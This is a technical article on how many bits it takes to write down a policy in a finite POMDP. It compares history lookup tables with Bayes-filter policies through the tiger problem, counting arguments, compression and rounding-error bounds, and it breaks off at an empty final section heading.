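# Description length of belief-filtering policies and history lookup tables in finite POMDPs

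## Policies under partial observation and what counts as their length

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that must act without seeing the full state of its environment. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes in a partly random way, and the agent receives a signal that gives only partial information about the new state. The model dates from the 1960s, and its standard applications include robotics, medicine and machine maintenance. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes a physician whose patient's symptoms fit several diseases. The physician can wait, order another test or start treatment. Waiting may let the disease progress, the test costs something, and the wrong treatment may do harm.

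A policy is a complete rule for acting in such a model, and there are two standard ways to write one down. One is a table that lists an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. The other is a procedure that turns the observations into probabilities over the hidden states, together with a map from those probabilities to actions. The two forms can produce identical behaviour but differ enormously in length, measured in bits. Which is shorter, and by how much, depends on how long the agent acts, how many different observations it can receive, and counting choices that are easy to leave unstated.

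### The model and the tiger problem

A finite POMDP has finite sets S of hidden states, A of actions and O of observations. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives reward R(s, a) and the environment moves to state s′ with transition probability T(s′ | s, a). The agent then observes o with observation probability Z(o | s′, a). A starting distribution b₀ gives the probability of each state before the agent acts. The agent takes H actions, where H is the horizon, and tries to maximize its expected total reward.

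Authors set this up in slightly different ways, and the differences matter when counting bits. In Spaan (2012), *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, every step begins with an action, so the first action comes before any observation. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, let the agent observe something first, which multiplies the number of possible histories at each decision by the number of observations. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, attach one fixed observation to every state and correctly note that this simpler model is just as general. However, converting a noisy sensor to that form means building the observation into the state, and the larger state set takes longer to write down.

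The running example is the tiger problem from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The hidden states are tiger-left and tiger-right, and the agent starts with probability 0.5 on each. It can open the left door, open the right door or listen. The agent receives 10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the door with the tiger and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's true side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door, and the growl the agent hears on that step is equally likely to come from either side.

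When the agent has one action left and no information, opening a door has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so listening is better, with a reward of −1. Opening a door is worthwhile only when the agent is at least 90% sure where the tiger is.

### Histories and beliefs

A history is the sequence of observations the agent has received so far. Many authors also include the agent's own actions, as *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) does. For a deterministic policy, the actions add no information because the policy and the observations determine them. The policy fixes the first action, the first observation then fixes the second action, and so on.

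A policy assigns an action to every history that can precede one of the H decisions. For the tiger problem with H = 3 there are seven such histories, counting the empty one, and the number roughly doubles with each further step. The best three-step policy listens twice. If the two growls come from the same side, it opens the opposite door; otherwise it listens once more. Its expected total reward is 2.72.

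The latest observation alone is often not enough to choose good actions. Spaan retells an example with two states that look identical to the agent. One action moves it from the first state to the second, and the other moves it back. Each action gives a reward of r if it moves the agent and −r if it doesn't. An agent that always repeats the same action succeeds at most once. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, so only its first move can fail.

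A belief is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. The Bayes filter computes it one step at a time. If the current belief is b, and the agent takes action a and observes o, the next belief b′ is

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each next state s′. The factor Z weights each state by how probable it makes the observation. The denominator P(o | b, a) is the total probability of the observation, or the numerator summed over all s′. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

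Suppose the tiger agent starts with probability 0.5 on each state, listens, and hears a growl from the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. Tiger-left gets the weight 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and tiger-right gets 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing by their total, 0.5, gives tiger-left a new probability of 0.85. A second growl from the left would raise it to about 0.97, while a growl from the right would return it to 0.5. As long as the agent keeps listening, its belief depends only on how many more growls came from the left than from the right, so the histories "left, right" and "right, left" lead to the same belief.

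Merging histories in this way does not lower the best achievable reward. In every finite POMDP with a finite horizon, some optimal policy depends on the history only through the current belief and the time step. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, so given the belief, the earlier history adds no information about future states, observations or rewards. Working backwards from the last step, one can therefore choose a best action for each belief at each time step and use it for every history that leads to that belief at that step.

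The result goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contains a short proof that equal beliefs imply equal distributions over future rewards. MIT's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 7* gives the backward recursion.

The statement includes the time step because the best action for a given belief can depend on how many actions remain. In the tiger problem, an agent that is 95% sure the tiger is on the left should open the right door if it has one action remaining, for an expected reward of 4.5. If it has two, it should listen first, for an expected total of 6.14. Opening at once would yield only 3.5, because the problem then resets and leaves nothing useful to do with the last action. In some other problems, the time remaining doesn't matter. In the MIT lecture's example, a searcher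 decides each period whether to look for a treasure of value V at a cost C, with a chance β of finding it if it is there. The best rule is always to search when the probability of treasure is at least C/(βV).

The result guarantees that there is a good belief-based policy, but not that every policy can be written as a function of the belief. A table can prescribe "open the right door after left-right, listen after right-left", but a filter that starts from 0.5 has the same belief after both histories, so a policy that uses only this belief cannot treat them differently. A fair comparison of lengths therefore has to hold the behaviour fixed, or at least the expected reward. The result also depends on the model as defined above. Hauskrecht notes that a belief over the current state is no longer sufficient when observations or actions are delayed.

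### Codes and decoders

Measuring the length of a policy requires a code, which is a prior agreement between a sender and a receiver on how to read a policy sent as a string of zeros and ones. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines a code through a decoding function D from binary strings to objects. The description length of an object x is then the length of the shortest string z for which D(z) = x. For policies, the receiver is a fixed program, the decoder, which reads the string and then acts on it.

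A policy's length depends on the code used to describe it. The three-step tiger policy is a list of seven entries, each one of three possible actions. At two bits per entry, the list takes 14 bits. Encoding the whole list as a single number out of 3⁷ = 2,187 takes only 12. If the decoder already contains the policy, one bit is enough to signal the decoder to run it. A length is therefore meaningful only when the code and the decoder's existing contents are specified.

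No code can give every policy a short description. There are fewer than 2ⁿ binary strings shorter than n bits, so any code for N different policies must give most of them descriptions of roughly log₂ N bits or more. A similar limit holds for prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. These codes are useful for descriptions with several parts, because the decoder can tell where each part stops. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords of a prefix code is at most 1, so if some codewords are very short, others must be longer.

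Measuring a policy by its shortest program in an ordinary programming language still leaves a choice of code, because the length depends on the language. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001, which shrinks to a one-line loop, while a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly does not shrink at all. By the invariance theorem, the shortest programs for a sequence in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant that does not depend on the sequence. This constant matters little for very long objects, but for a 12-bit policy it may well exceed the length being measured. Grünwald gives the same warning about small samples of data. In addition, no program can find the shortest description in every case. Explicit codes, with a stated number of bits for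 each field, avoid both difficulties, but they give only an upper bound unless a separate argument shows that no code could do better.

The decoder's contents matter especially for the length of belief-based policies. The decoder must include the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, which is the same for every POMDP, but it may or may not include the probabilities T and Z of the particular environment. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that the filter is quite simple to construct from a given model, so if the decoder already has the model, specifying the filter takes almost no extra bits.

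### Length, memory and time

People who call a policy small may be referring to any of three quantities. Description length is the number of bits needed to write the policy down. Working memory is the number of bits the agent carries from one step to the next. Running time is the computation needed to produce each action.

The tiger problem has a policy simple enough to write in all three forms. For an agent that acts indefinitely and discounts later rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues find that it is optimal to listen until the growls from one side outnumber those from the other by two, then open the door on the side with fewer growls and start again. Over a finite horizon, this rule is not always optimal in the last few steps, but it is still a definite policy.

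| Form of the same policy | Description length | Working memory | Work per action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History table | One action per history, roughly doubling with each extra step | The sounds so far, up to H − 1 bits | One lookup |
| Bayes filter with two cutoffs | A fixed set of stored numbers | One stored probability | A few multiplications, a division, two comparisons |
| Counter from −2 to 2 | 40 bits | 3 bits | One lookup |

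The counter has five memory states. Each takes 8 bits to describe, whatever the horizon, with two bits for the action and three for each of two pointers to the next state, one pointer per sound. The history table has by far the longest description of the three, but it needs only modest working memory. Zhang and Liu note in *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that, in general, the memory needed to hold the past grows linearly with time, while the number of possible pasts grows exponentially.

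Description length is different from working memory, although researchers measure both in bits. The "B-bit" controllers of Kutay and colleagues are policies with at most 2^B memory states. The B bits don't include the rules that choose actions and update the memory, which may even change at every time step, so the definition doesn't limit the length of those rules. These controllers also use the newest observation when choosing an action, and that observation doesn't count toward the B bits. Four states are then enough for the tiger rule (a lead of one on the left, no lead, a lead of one on the right, and "a door has just opened"), which reduces its memory from 3 bits to 2.

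Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, describes the same habit in the theory of games on graphs, where researchers often measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the machine that plays it. He argues that the field's shared idea of simplicity is partly a side effect of that choice of representation. The tiger rule supports this on a small scale, since its size can correctly be given as either three bits of memory or 40 bits of text.

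A policy can also be slow to run even when its program is short and it carries little information from step to step. For example, a program that contains the POMDP and searches through possible futures whenever it needs an action can meet both conditions but take far too long to be useful. In *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2014) recall a related result about reactive plans, which give an action for every state from which the goal can be reached. In general, such plans cannot be compact, efficient and correct all at once.

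### Conventions

All policies from here on are deterministic. With a single known starting belief, this restriction does not lower the best achievable expected return, as Sinha and Mahajan (2024) explain in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* for agents that remember everything. A randomised policy is equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random, so its expected return is an average over deterministic policies and cannot exceed that of the best one.

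The known start matters here, because randomness can help when an adversary chooses the starting state. Brice and colleagues give a one-step example with two possible starts. One action earns a reward only from the first start and another only from the second, so neither action alone can guarantee any reward, but a fair coin flip between them guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Randomness can also help an agent that has too little memory. In the example of the two identical-looking states, a memoryless agent that flips a coin breaks even on average, while one that repeats a single action loses on every move after the first.

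The horizon H is finite and known. Since the start is also known, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, at most one per history. A finite horizon also avoids the problem of undecidability. Brice and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can compute exact values for every infinite-horizon POMDP.

Each stored number takes k bits. Some rounding is unavoidable in general, since Zhang and Liu point out that exact belief probabilities could require unlimited precision. In the tiger rule, rounding does little harm over a short run because any cutoff between 0.85 and 0.97 gives the same behaviour. Elsewhere, a rounded belief may fall on the wrong side of a cutoff and reduce the agent's reward. A statement about length therefore has to specify whether the policy must be exactly optimal or may fall short by some amount ε, since the length can depend heavily on ε. For example, over three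 steps of the tiger problem, an agent that always listens scores −3, which is 5.72 below the best possible score. If that shortfall is acceptable, the policy is a single action.

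## The table from histories to actions

A history table has to cover every decision the agent might face. One history, the empty one, precedes the first decision. Each new observation can extend a history in |O| ways, so |O| histories can precede the second decision, |O|² the third and |O|^(H−1) the last. The total number of entries is

N = 1 + |O| + |O|² + ... + |O|^(H−1) = (|O|^H − 1)/(|O| − 1)

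Multiplying the sum by |O| and subtracting the original sum leaves |O|^H − 1, and dividing this by |O| − 1 gives the closed form when |O| > 1. If |O| = 1, the observations carry no information, N is H, and the table is a fixed list of actions.

The same formula counts the nodes of a policy tree, which has an action at each node and a branch for each observation. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2007) uses such trees for problems in which several agents act without sharing their observations. Its example tree, with two observations and three steps, has seven nodes, the same as the number of entries in the three-step tiger table.

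### Leaving out the histories

Each entry is one of |A| actions, so the table takes N log₂|A| bits, rounded up to a whole number. This assumes the decoder already knows the order of the entries, so the table only has to list the actions. One suitable order sorts histories by length and then alphabetically. If the empty history has index 0 and the observations are numbered from 1 to |O|, the history with index i followed by observation j has index |O|·i + j. In the tiger problem, with left as 1 and right as 2, "right" has index 2 and "right, left" has index 2·2 + 1 = 5. The agent can update the index after each growl and look up the corresponding action.

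Writing out the histories would take far more bits than writing out the actions. A ten-step tiger table has 1,023 entries, and its actions fit in 1,622 bits. The growls in its histories would add 8,194 bits, even without separators between histories.

A table can omit its keys even when they don't form a neat list. A static function is a data structure that returns the correct value for every key in a given set and an arbitrary value for any other key. *Learned Static Function Data Structures* (Hermann, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of web addresses labelled as good, AI slop or phishing. A static function can store these labels in fewer than two bits per address, however long the addresses are. If the three labels are random and equally likely, no method can average less than log₂ 3 bits per address. *Static Retrieval Revisited* (2025) gives the corresponding limit of nv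 bits for n keys with v-bit values. A policy table that covers only the likely histories can therefore omit its keys if an arbitrary action is acceptable after any other history.

### When past actions belong in the key

If the key also includes the agent's past actions, each step extends a history in |A||O| ways instead of |O|, and Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, give the resulting total as

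((|A||O|)^H − 1)/(|A||O| − 1)

For the tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, this means 43 entries instead of 7 at H = 3, and 12,093,235 instead of 1,023 at H = 10. A deterministic policy never uses most of the entries in the larger table. Of the 36 possible histories with two actions and two growls, it can reach only four. The other 32 include actions that the policy would not have taken.

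As Oliehoek and colleagues explain, policies that choose actions at random generally need the longer key. Suppose the tiger agent flips a coin to decide whether to listen or open the left door, and then hears a growl from the left. The growl is evidence about where the tiger is if the agent listened, but not if it opened the door, because opening the door resets the problem. The agent therefore has to remember which action it took. A deterministic agent needs the longer key only if it must also act well after departures from its policy, for example when an operator overrides it for one step.

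Including the actions in the key adds no entries if the table lists only the histories that the policy can reach. Aras and colleagues write a policy as a set of sequences of alternating actions and observations, and their seven-node tree becomes seven sequences. For planning, they represent this set as a string with one bit for every possible sequence, set to 1 if the policy contains it. For the three-step tiger problem, this string has 129 bits, compared with 12 for the plain table. The longer form makes it easier to search for a good policy. Aras and colleagues used it to solve a four-step, two-agent tiger problem in 72 seconds, while earlier algorithms had taken several hours.

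### Growth with the horizon and the observations

The number of entries grows quickly in both directions.

| Observations | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 31 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| 4 | 341 | 349,525 | 366,503,875,925 |
| 10 | 11,111 | 1,111,111,111 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |

With three actions, the two-observation table for H = 20 takes about 208 kilobytes. The ten-observation table takes about 220 megabytes for H = 10 and 2.2 million terabytes for H = 20.

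Most of the table's entries are for the last decision. Their share is about half with two possible observations and nine tenths with ten. Each history before that decision is a sequence of H − 1 observations, so there are |O|^(H−1) of them, and extending the horizon by one step multiplies this count by |O|. For a fixed horizon, the table grows as a polynomial in |O| of degree H − 1. Doubling the number of possible observations at H = 10 multiplies the number of entries for the last decision by 2⁹ = 512.

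An observation often combines several sensor readings, so |O| can grow exponentially with the number of sensors. An agent with ten on-off sensors can receive 1,024 different observations. At H = 3, its table has 1,049,601 entries, slightly more than the tiger table has at H = 20. Before their last decision, the two agents have received almost the same amount of raw data, 20 bits for the ten-sensor agent and 19 for the tiger agent.

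*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) makes a similar count and cites the space that policies require as a reason to look for compact representations. Its total is |O| times larger because its sum starts with histories of one observation instead of the empty history. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2022) also points out that storing a history-dependent policy as a table takes exponential memory. Tables indexed only by the last few observations avoid this growth, but they cannot express every policy.

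There are |A|^N different tables. For the tiger problem, this number is 2,187 at H = 3, more than 14 million at H = 4 and about 10⁴⁸⁸ at H = 10. It grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, while the length of a single table grows exponentially.

### Compressing the actions

If some actions are much more common than others, the table can be shorter than N log₂|A| bits. Let p_a be the share of entries that contain action a. The empirical entropy of the entries is

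e = Σₐ p_a log₂(1/p_a)

bits per entry. It is log₂|A| if all actions are equally common and 0 if every entry is the same.

A code with two fields comes close to Ne bits. The first field gives the number of times each action occurs and needs at most about |A| log₂(N + 1) bits, which is negligible for a large table. The second gives the table's position in a list of all tables with those counts. There are at most 2^(Ne) such tables, so the second field needs at most Ne bits, rounded up.

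For a small table, the number of bits needed to state how often each action appears is not negligible. The best three-step tiger policy listens in five of its seven entries and opens each door in one. Only 42 tables have these counts, so six bits are enough to identify the right one. But there are 36 possible sets of counts, so stating the counts takes another six bits. The total is 12 bits, the same as for the uncompressed table.

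Compression shortens the list of actions at longer horizons. For example, one tiger rule opens a door once one side leads by two growls. At H = 10, its table opens a door in 198 of the 1,023 entries, 99 for each door, so e ≈ 0.90 and the actions compress from 1,622 bits to about 923. At H = 20, they compress from 1.66 million bits to about 966,000.

These savings of a little over 40% do not offset one extra step of the horizon, since the compressed table for H = 11 is longer than the uncompressed table for H = 10. As the horizon grows, the share of entries that open a door approaches one fifth and e approaches 0.92, so the compressed table still doubles with each extra step. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argues more generally that even a maximally efficient entropy code grows with the number of entries. To cancel the growth, e would have to shrink by a factor of about |O| with every step, so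 almost all the new entries would have to contain the same action.

Practical codes may use more bits than the entropy. A prefix code that gives each action its own codeword uses at least one bit per entry, however predictable the entry is. For the ten-step tiger rule, the best such code uses one bit for "listen" and two for each door, for a total of 1,221 bits. *Consensus for Compressed Static Functions* (Rosch and Ziegler, 2026) describes a structure whose size can get as close to Ne as desired while still allowing fast lookups. The structure takes longer to build as its size gets closer to Ne, and Rosch and Ziegler report that their implementation is not yet competitive in practice. For description length alone, the two-field code is enough, because the decoder can unpack the whole table before the agent starts.

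Another option is to name a default action and list only the exceptions. Consider a ten-step policy that always listens, except after nine growls from the left, when it opens the right door. Its one exception takes 11 bits, ten for the position and one for the door. The rule with the lead of two has 198 exceptions, and listing them takes 2,178 bits, more than the uncompressed table. At this horizon, the list is shorter than the table only if it has at most 147 exceptions.

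Hermann and colleagues describe a way to store a table in which one value dominates without recording the exact positions of the exceptions. A Bloom filter, which stores a set approximately and compactly, flags every exception along with a few entries that have the dominant value. A second structure stores the correct value for every flagged entry. Each exception then takes less space, but the total still grows exponentially if exceptions remain a fixed share of the table.

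Run-length coding can take far fewer than Ne bits for some policies. It replaces each run of identical neighbouring entries with the action and the run's length. Consider a doctor who orders a test, sees a positive or negative result, and then gives treatment A or treatment B for the remaining 19 of 20 steps, whatever else happens. Each treatment fills half of the later entries, so e is about 1 and entropy coding takes more than a million bits. When the histories of each length are listed alphabetically, those that begin with the same test result are adjacent, so the whole table has only 39 runs. With two bits for the action and 19 for the length, the runs take 819 bits in total.

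The entropy e depends only on how often each action occurs. A run-length code also uses where the actions occur, and here the first test result can be read from an entry's position. The same code barely shortens the table for the tiger rule, because its openings are scattered. No two neighbouring entries open the same door, so at H = 10 the 198 openings alone make 198 separate runs, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the size of the table.

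A learned model can exploit less obvious patterns. Hermann and colleagues train a model to predict each value from its key and store only the information needed to correct the predictions. On one set of web addresses, with "phishing" and "good" labels about equally common, the corrections took 0.053 bits per address, while any code based only on label frequencies needs at least 0.99. The full description must also include the model, unless the decoder already has it. If the model predicts every value with certainty, it needs no corrections and is the entire description. A belief-based policy is a model of this kind, because its filter and belief-to-action map compute every entry the table would store.

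### Why most tables have no short description

There are |A|^N tables but only 2^(m+1) − 1 binary strings of at most m bits, including the empty string, so at most 2^(m+1) − 1 tables can have descriptions of m bits or fewer. The same limit applies to any other set of policies.

The three-step tiger problem has 2,187 tables. At most 63 of them, or 2.9%, can have descriptions of five bits or fewer, and at most 511, or 23%, can have descriptions of eight bits or fewer. There are only 2,047 descriptions of ten bits or fewer, so at least 140 tables need 11 bits or more. The uncompressed code uses 12 bits for every table.

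Fewer than one table in 1,000 has a description at least 11 bits shorter than N log₂|A|, whatever the table's size. With two actions, a table is a string of N bits, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states that more than three quarters of all strings of a given length cannot be shortened by more than two bits. Large savings are very rare for large tables. In the tiger problem at H = 10, for example, fewer than one table in 10²⁴³ has a description half as long as the uncompressed one.

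The argument holds for any decoder chosen before the table is known. Shen (2015) notes in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that a decoder can give some strings short descriptions only if other strings lose theirs. A lemma in *Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort* extends the bound to the members of any finite set, even when the decoder already has the set and any other fixed information. So even a decoder that contains the full POMDP cannot shorten most of the tables that an agent in that POMDP could follow.

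The count doesn't identify which tables are incompressible, and proving that a particular table is incompressible can be impossible. Suppose a coin toss determines each of the 1,048,575 entries in a 20-step table with two actions and two observations. The table almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits. But Shen shows that any sound formal theory has a limit on how many bits it can prove a particular string needs. He puts this limit at no more than roughly 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and decoder. Proving this table incompressible would require proving a bound about ten times that limit.

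Belief-based policies can have short descriptions only because they make up a tiny fraction of all tables. In the tiger problem, the belief depends only on how far one side leads in growls since the last reset. After t observations, this lead is a whole number between −t and t, so there are at most 2t + 1 possible beliefs. Over ten decisions, that makes at most 100 combinations of belief and time step. Policies that use only the belief and the time step can therefore produce at most 3¹⁰⁰ of the 3¹⁰²³ possible tables, or at most one in 3⁹²³. If the decoder already contains the tiger model, 159 bits are enough to identify any of these belief-based tables. Every other table treats some histories differently even though they lead to the same belief at the same time.

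An incompressible table can still be the best policy for some POMDP. But if a fixed planner can compute the table from that POMDP, any description of the POMDP also describes the table, so the POMDP must take at least about as many bits to write down as the table.

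## The bits needed to write down a Bayes filter

The 159 bits that identify a belief-based policy for the ten-step tiger problem are enough only if the decoder already contains the tiger model. Otherwise, the description must also include the model's probabilities.

For each action and state, an explicit filter stores a distribution over next states. Its |S| probabilities sum to 1, so the last one follows from the other |S| − 1. In the same way, each distribution over observations takes |O| − 1 numbers and the starting belief takes |S| − 1. The total is

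|A||S|(|S| − 1) + |A||S|(|O| − 1) + |S| − 1

For the tiger problem, this gives 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 numbers. All are multiples of 1/20, so each can be written exactly as an integer from 0 to 20. That takes 5 bits per number, or 65 bits in all. The sizes of the three sets and the denominator add 18 bits in a standard prefix code for whole numbers. The arithmetic of Bayes' rule is built into the decoder, so it adds no bits. The filter doesn't use the rewards, which matter only for the belief-to-action map.

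Each additional possible observation adds |A||S| numbers to the filter, so the filter grows linearly in |O|, while the history table grows as a polynomial of degree H − 1. With ten on-off sensors, the tiger agent would have 1,024 possible observations, and its filter would have 6,145 numbers, which take about 12 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Its history table would take 208 kilobytes at H = 3 and grow about a thousandfold with each further step.

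The horizon does not appear in the formula because the filter reuses the same probabilities at every step. In some models, the probabilities change over time. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022), for example, allows different observation probabilities at each step. If every probability can change, the filter needs a new set for each of its H − 1 updates, so its length grows linearly in H. A 20-step tiger problem of this kind has 229 numbers, which take 1,145 bits at 5 bits each, compared with 1.66 million bits for the table.

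### How precise the numbers must be

Few models have probabilities as convenient as the tiger problem's, so k usually has to be large enough to make rounding harmless. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also the smallest probability with which paired draws from the two distributions can differ.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the stored model's joint distribution of the next state and observation is within total variation distance e of the true one. Run one policy in both models, pairing the random draws so that they differ as rarely as possible. While the two runs have produced the same states and observations, the policy takes the same actions in both. Each update separates them with probability at most e. There are t − 1 updates before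 the t-th action, so the expected reward for that action differs by at most (t − 1)eR. Summing over all H actions, the stored model misjudges the policy's value by at most

eR · H(H − 1)/2

An error of e₀ in the starting belief adds at most e₀RH.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the same bound for fully observed problems. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) proves a version for any history-based policy in a POMDP. This version has a larger constant, but it weights each error by how often the policy visits the corresponding state, so a badly rounded probability has little effect in a state the agent rarely enters.

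An agent that follows the best policy for the stored model loses at most twice this error, because that policy's value under the stored model may be too high by the full error and the truly best policy's value too low by the same amount. Using the rounded filter adds no loss, because the filter and its map together are just another policy based on histories. The map must be computed for the rounded model, since cutoffs chosen for exact beliefs may not suit rounded ones.

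To turn this into a value of k, write every probability as a multiple of 1/B, where B = 2^k − 1. Rounding down all but the last probability in a distribution over n outcomes, and giving the remainder to the last, moves the distribution by at most (n − 1)/B. The total loss is then at most R · H(H + 1)(|S| + |O| − 2)/B. Keeping it below ε requires about

k = 2 log₂ H + log₂(|S| + |O| − 2) + log₂(R/ε)

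bits per number. Doubling the horizon therefore adds two bits to each. If the target is instead a fixed average loss per action, it adds only one. The second term means that the filter grows slightly faster than linearly in |O|.

For a POMDP with ten states, ten observations, three actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the filter has 549 numbers. The following precision guarantees a total loss of at most 0.1:

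| Horizon | Bits per number | Bits for the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15 | 8,235 |
| 100 | 21 | 11,529 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 15,372 |

The filter's description length less than doubles when the horizon becomes 100 times longer, whereas the history lookup table already has more than a billion entries at H = 10.

The error can grow quadratically, as the bound allows. In an example from Lobel and Parr, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the wrong model has probability e of leaving it at each step for a state that gives no reward. For small e, the resulting error almost equals the bound. For large e, the simple formula overshoots because it keeps counting probability that has already left the rewarding state. With e = 0.01 and H = 1,000, it allows an error of 4,995, although no policy can collect a total reward above 1,000. Lobel and Parr's sharper formula gives 900. *Theoretical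 Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement requires fitting the model to a better objective, since a finer analysis of the same error cannot help. This suggests that a code should use more bits for the probabilities that affect good policies.

In some problems, much coarser rounding can be harmless. With 3 bits per number, the tiger's 0.85 becomes 6/7 and its 0.5 becomes 3/7 or 4/7. If 4/7 is the probability of tiger-left, a lead of one growl gives a belief of at most 0.889 and a lead of two gives at least 0.964. A cutoff of 0.9 then produces the same behaviour as before, and the 13 numbers take only 39 bits. The general bound is much looser and allows the rounded model's best ten-step policy to fall about 915 points short. But with 2 bits per number, 0.85 rounds to 1, so the agent treats the first growl as proof and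 opens a door, for an expected reward of −6.5.

### When the filter forgets its errors

The general bound assumes that an early error can affect everything that follows. In many filters, however, the effect of old errors fades over time, a property called filter stability. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) defines this property strictly, requiring the distance between any two beliefs to shrink at every step, whatever the agent does and observes.

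The tiger problem fails this test. If one filter gives tiger-left a probability of 0.03 and another gives it 0.15, a growl from the left raises these to 0.15 and 0.5, so the gap nearly triples. Now suppose the tiger changes sides with probability 0.3 each time the agent listens. Accounting for this possible move pulls every belief towards 0.5 before the growl is heard, so each update shrinks the gap between two beliefs to less than 40% of its previous size. If every update introduces a new error r, the accumulated error never exceeds r/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7r, however long the agent listens.

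De Castro, Gassiat and Le Corff (2015), in *Consistent estimation of the filtering and marginal smoothing distributions*, prove that in models without actions, if every transition has probability at least δ > 0, the error caused by wrong parameters has a bound that does not grow with time. The influence of the starting belief is multiplied by 1 − δ/(1 − δ) at each step. For the restless tiger, this factor is about 0.57, so 0.4% of the influence remains after ten steps.

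For an agent that acts, Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, study a controller that uses the wrong model both to update its beliefs and to choose its actions. One of their sufficient conditions for forgetting is

(1 − δ_T)(3 − 2δ_Z) < 1

δ_T is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and δ_Z is the corresponding overlap for observations. Listening to the restless tiger gives 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96, which barely satisfies the condition, although the direct calculation shows much faster forgetting. When both the true and the approximate model satisfy such a condition, the long-run average loss is at most a constant times the model error. A fixed k is then enough for a fixed average loss per action at any horizon. Keeping the total loss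 fixed still takes one more bit per number each time the horizon doubles.

Even if a filter forgets errors quickly, rounding its probabilities can be harmful, because a small error in the model can affect rewards over many steps. Suppose an agent must choose between two machines, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step while it works. One never breaks, and the other breaks permanently with probability 0.001 per step. The agent can always see whether its machine is working, so its belief about the current state is never wrong. If 0.001 is rounded to 0, the machines look equally good, and choosing the one that can break loses an average of about 4.8 of the 100 points available over 100 steps. This loss initially grows with the square of the horizon. Golowich and colleagues prove that sufficiently informative observations make a filter forget a wrong starting belief exponentially fast, but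 such observations don't prevent this loss, because the breakdown is permanent.

### Large state spaces and compact models

The number of transition probabilities grows with the square of |S|, so even a simple model can take many bits to write down as full matrices. A robot with four actions on a 100 × 100 grid has 10,000 possible positions, and its full transition matrices contain about 400 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they take 800 megabytes.

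Most of these numbers are zero, because the robot can only stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell. A sparse description takes about 670 kilobytes. For each position and action, it lists the five possible next positions, at 14 bits each, and four probabilities. If the robot slips in the same way everywhere, a short program can generate all the probabilities from a map of the walls, which takes one bit per cell, or 1.25 kilobytes. The filter behaves the same way under all three descriptions.

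A factored model saves space by splitting the state into variables. Boutilier and Poole's *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* describes a robot that fetches coffee. Five yes-or-no variables record whether it is raining, whether the robot has an umbrella, whether the robot is wet, whether it has coffee and whether the user wants coffee. These variables give 32 states, so a full transition matrix has 32 × 31 = 992 independent numbers for each action.

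Boutilier and Poole use a Bayesian network instead, which gives each variable's new value a probability that depends only on the variables that influence it. Whether the robot is wet after fetching coffee depends on the rain, the umbrella and whether it was already wet, which makes eight cases. A decision tree reduces these to four, because a wet robot stays wet and a dry one gets wet only if it is raining and the robot has no umbrella. If each of the other four variables depends only on its own previous value, the network needs 16 numbers even without the tree, plus 25 bits to record which variables influence which.

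The savings increase rapidly with the number of variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each depending on at most three others, a network needs at most 160 numbers per action, while a full matrix needs about 1.1 trillion. Such savings require regularity in the environment, because the counting argument for history tables also shows that most matrices have no description much shorter than the full list of their entries.

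### What the filter has to remember

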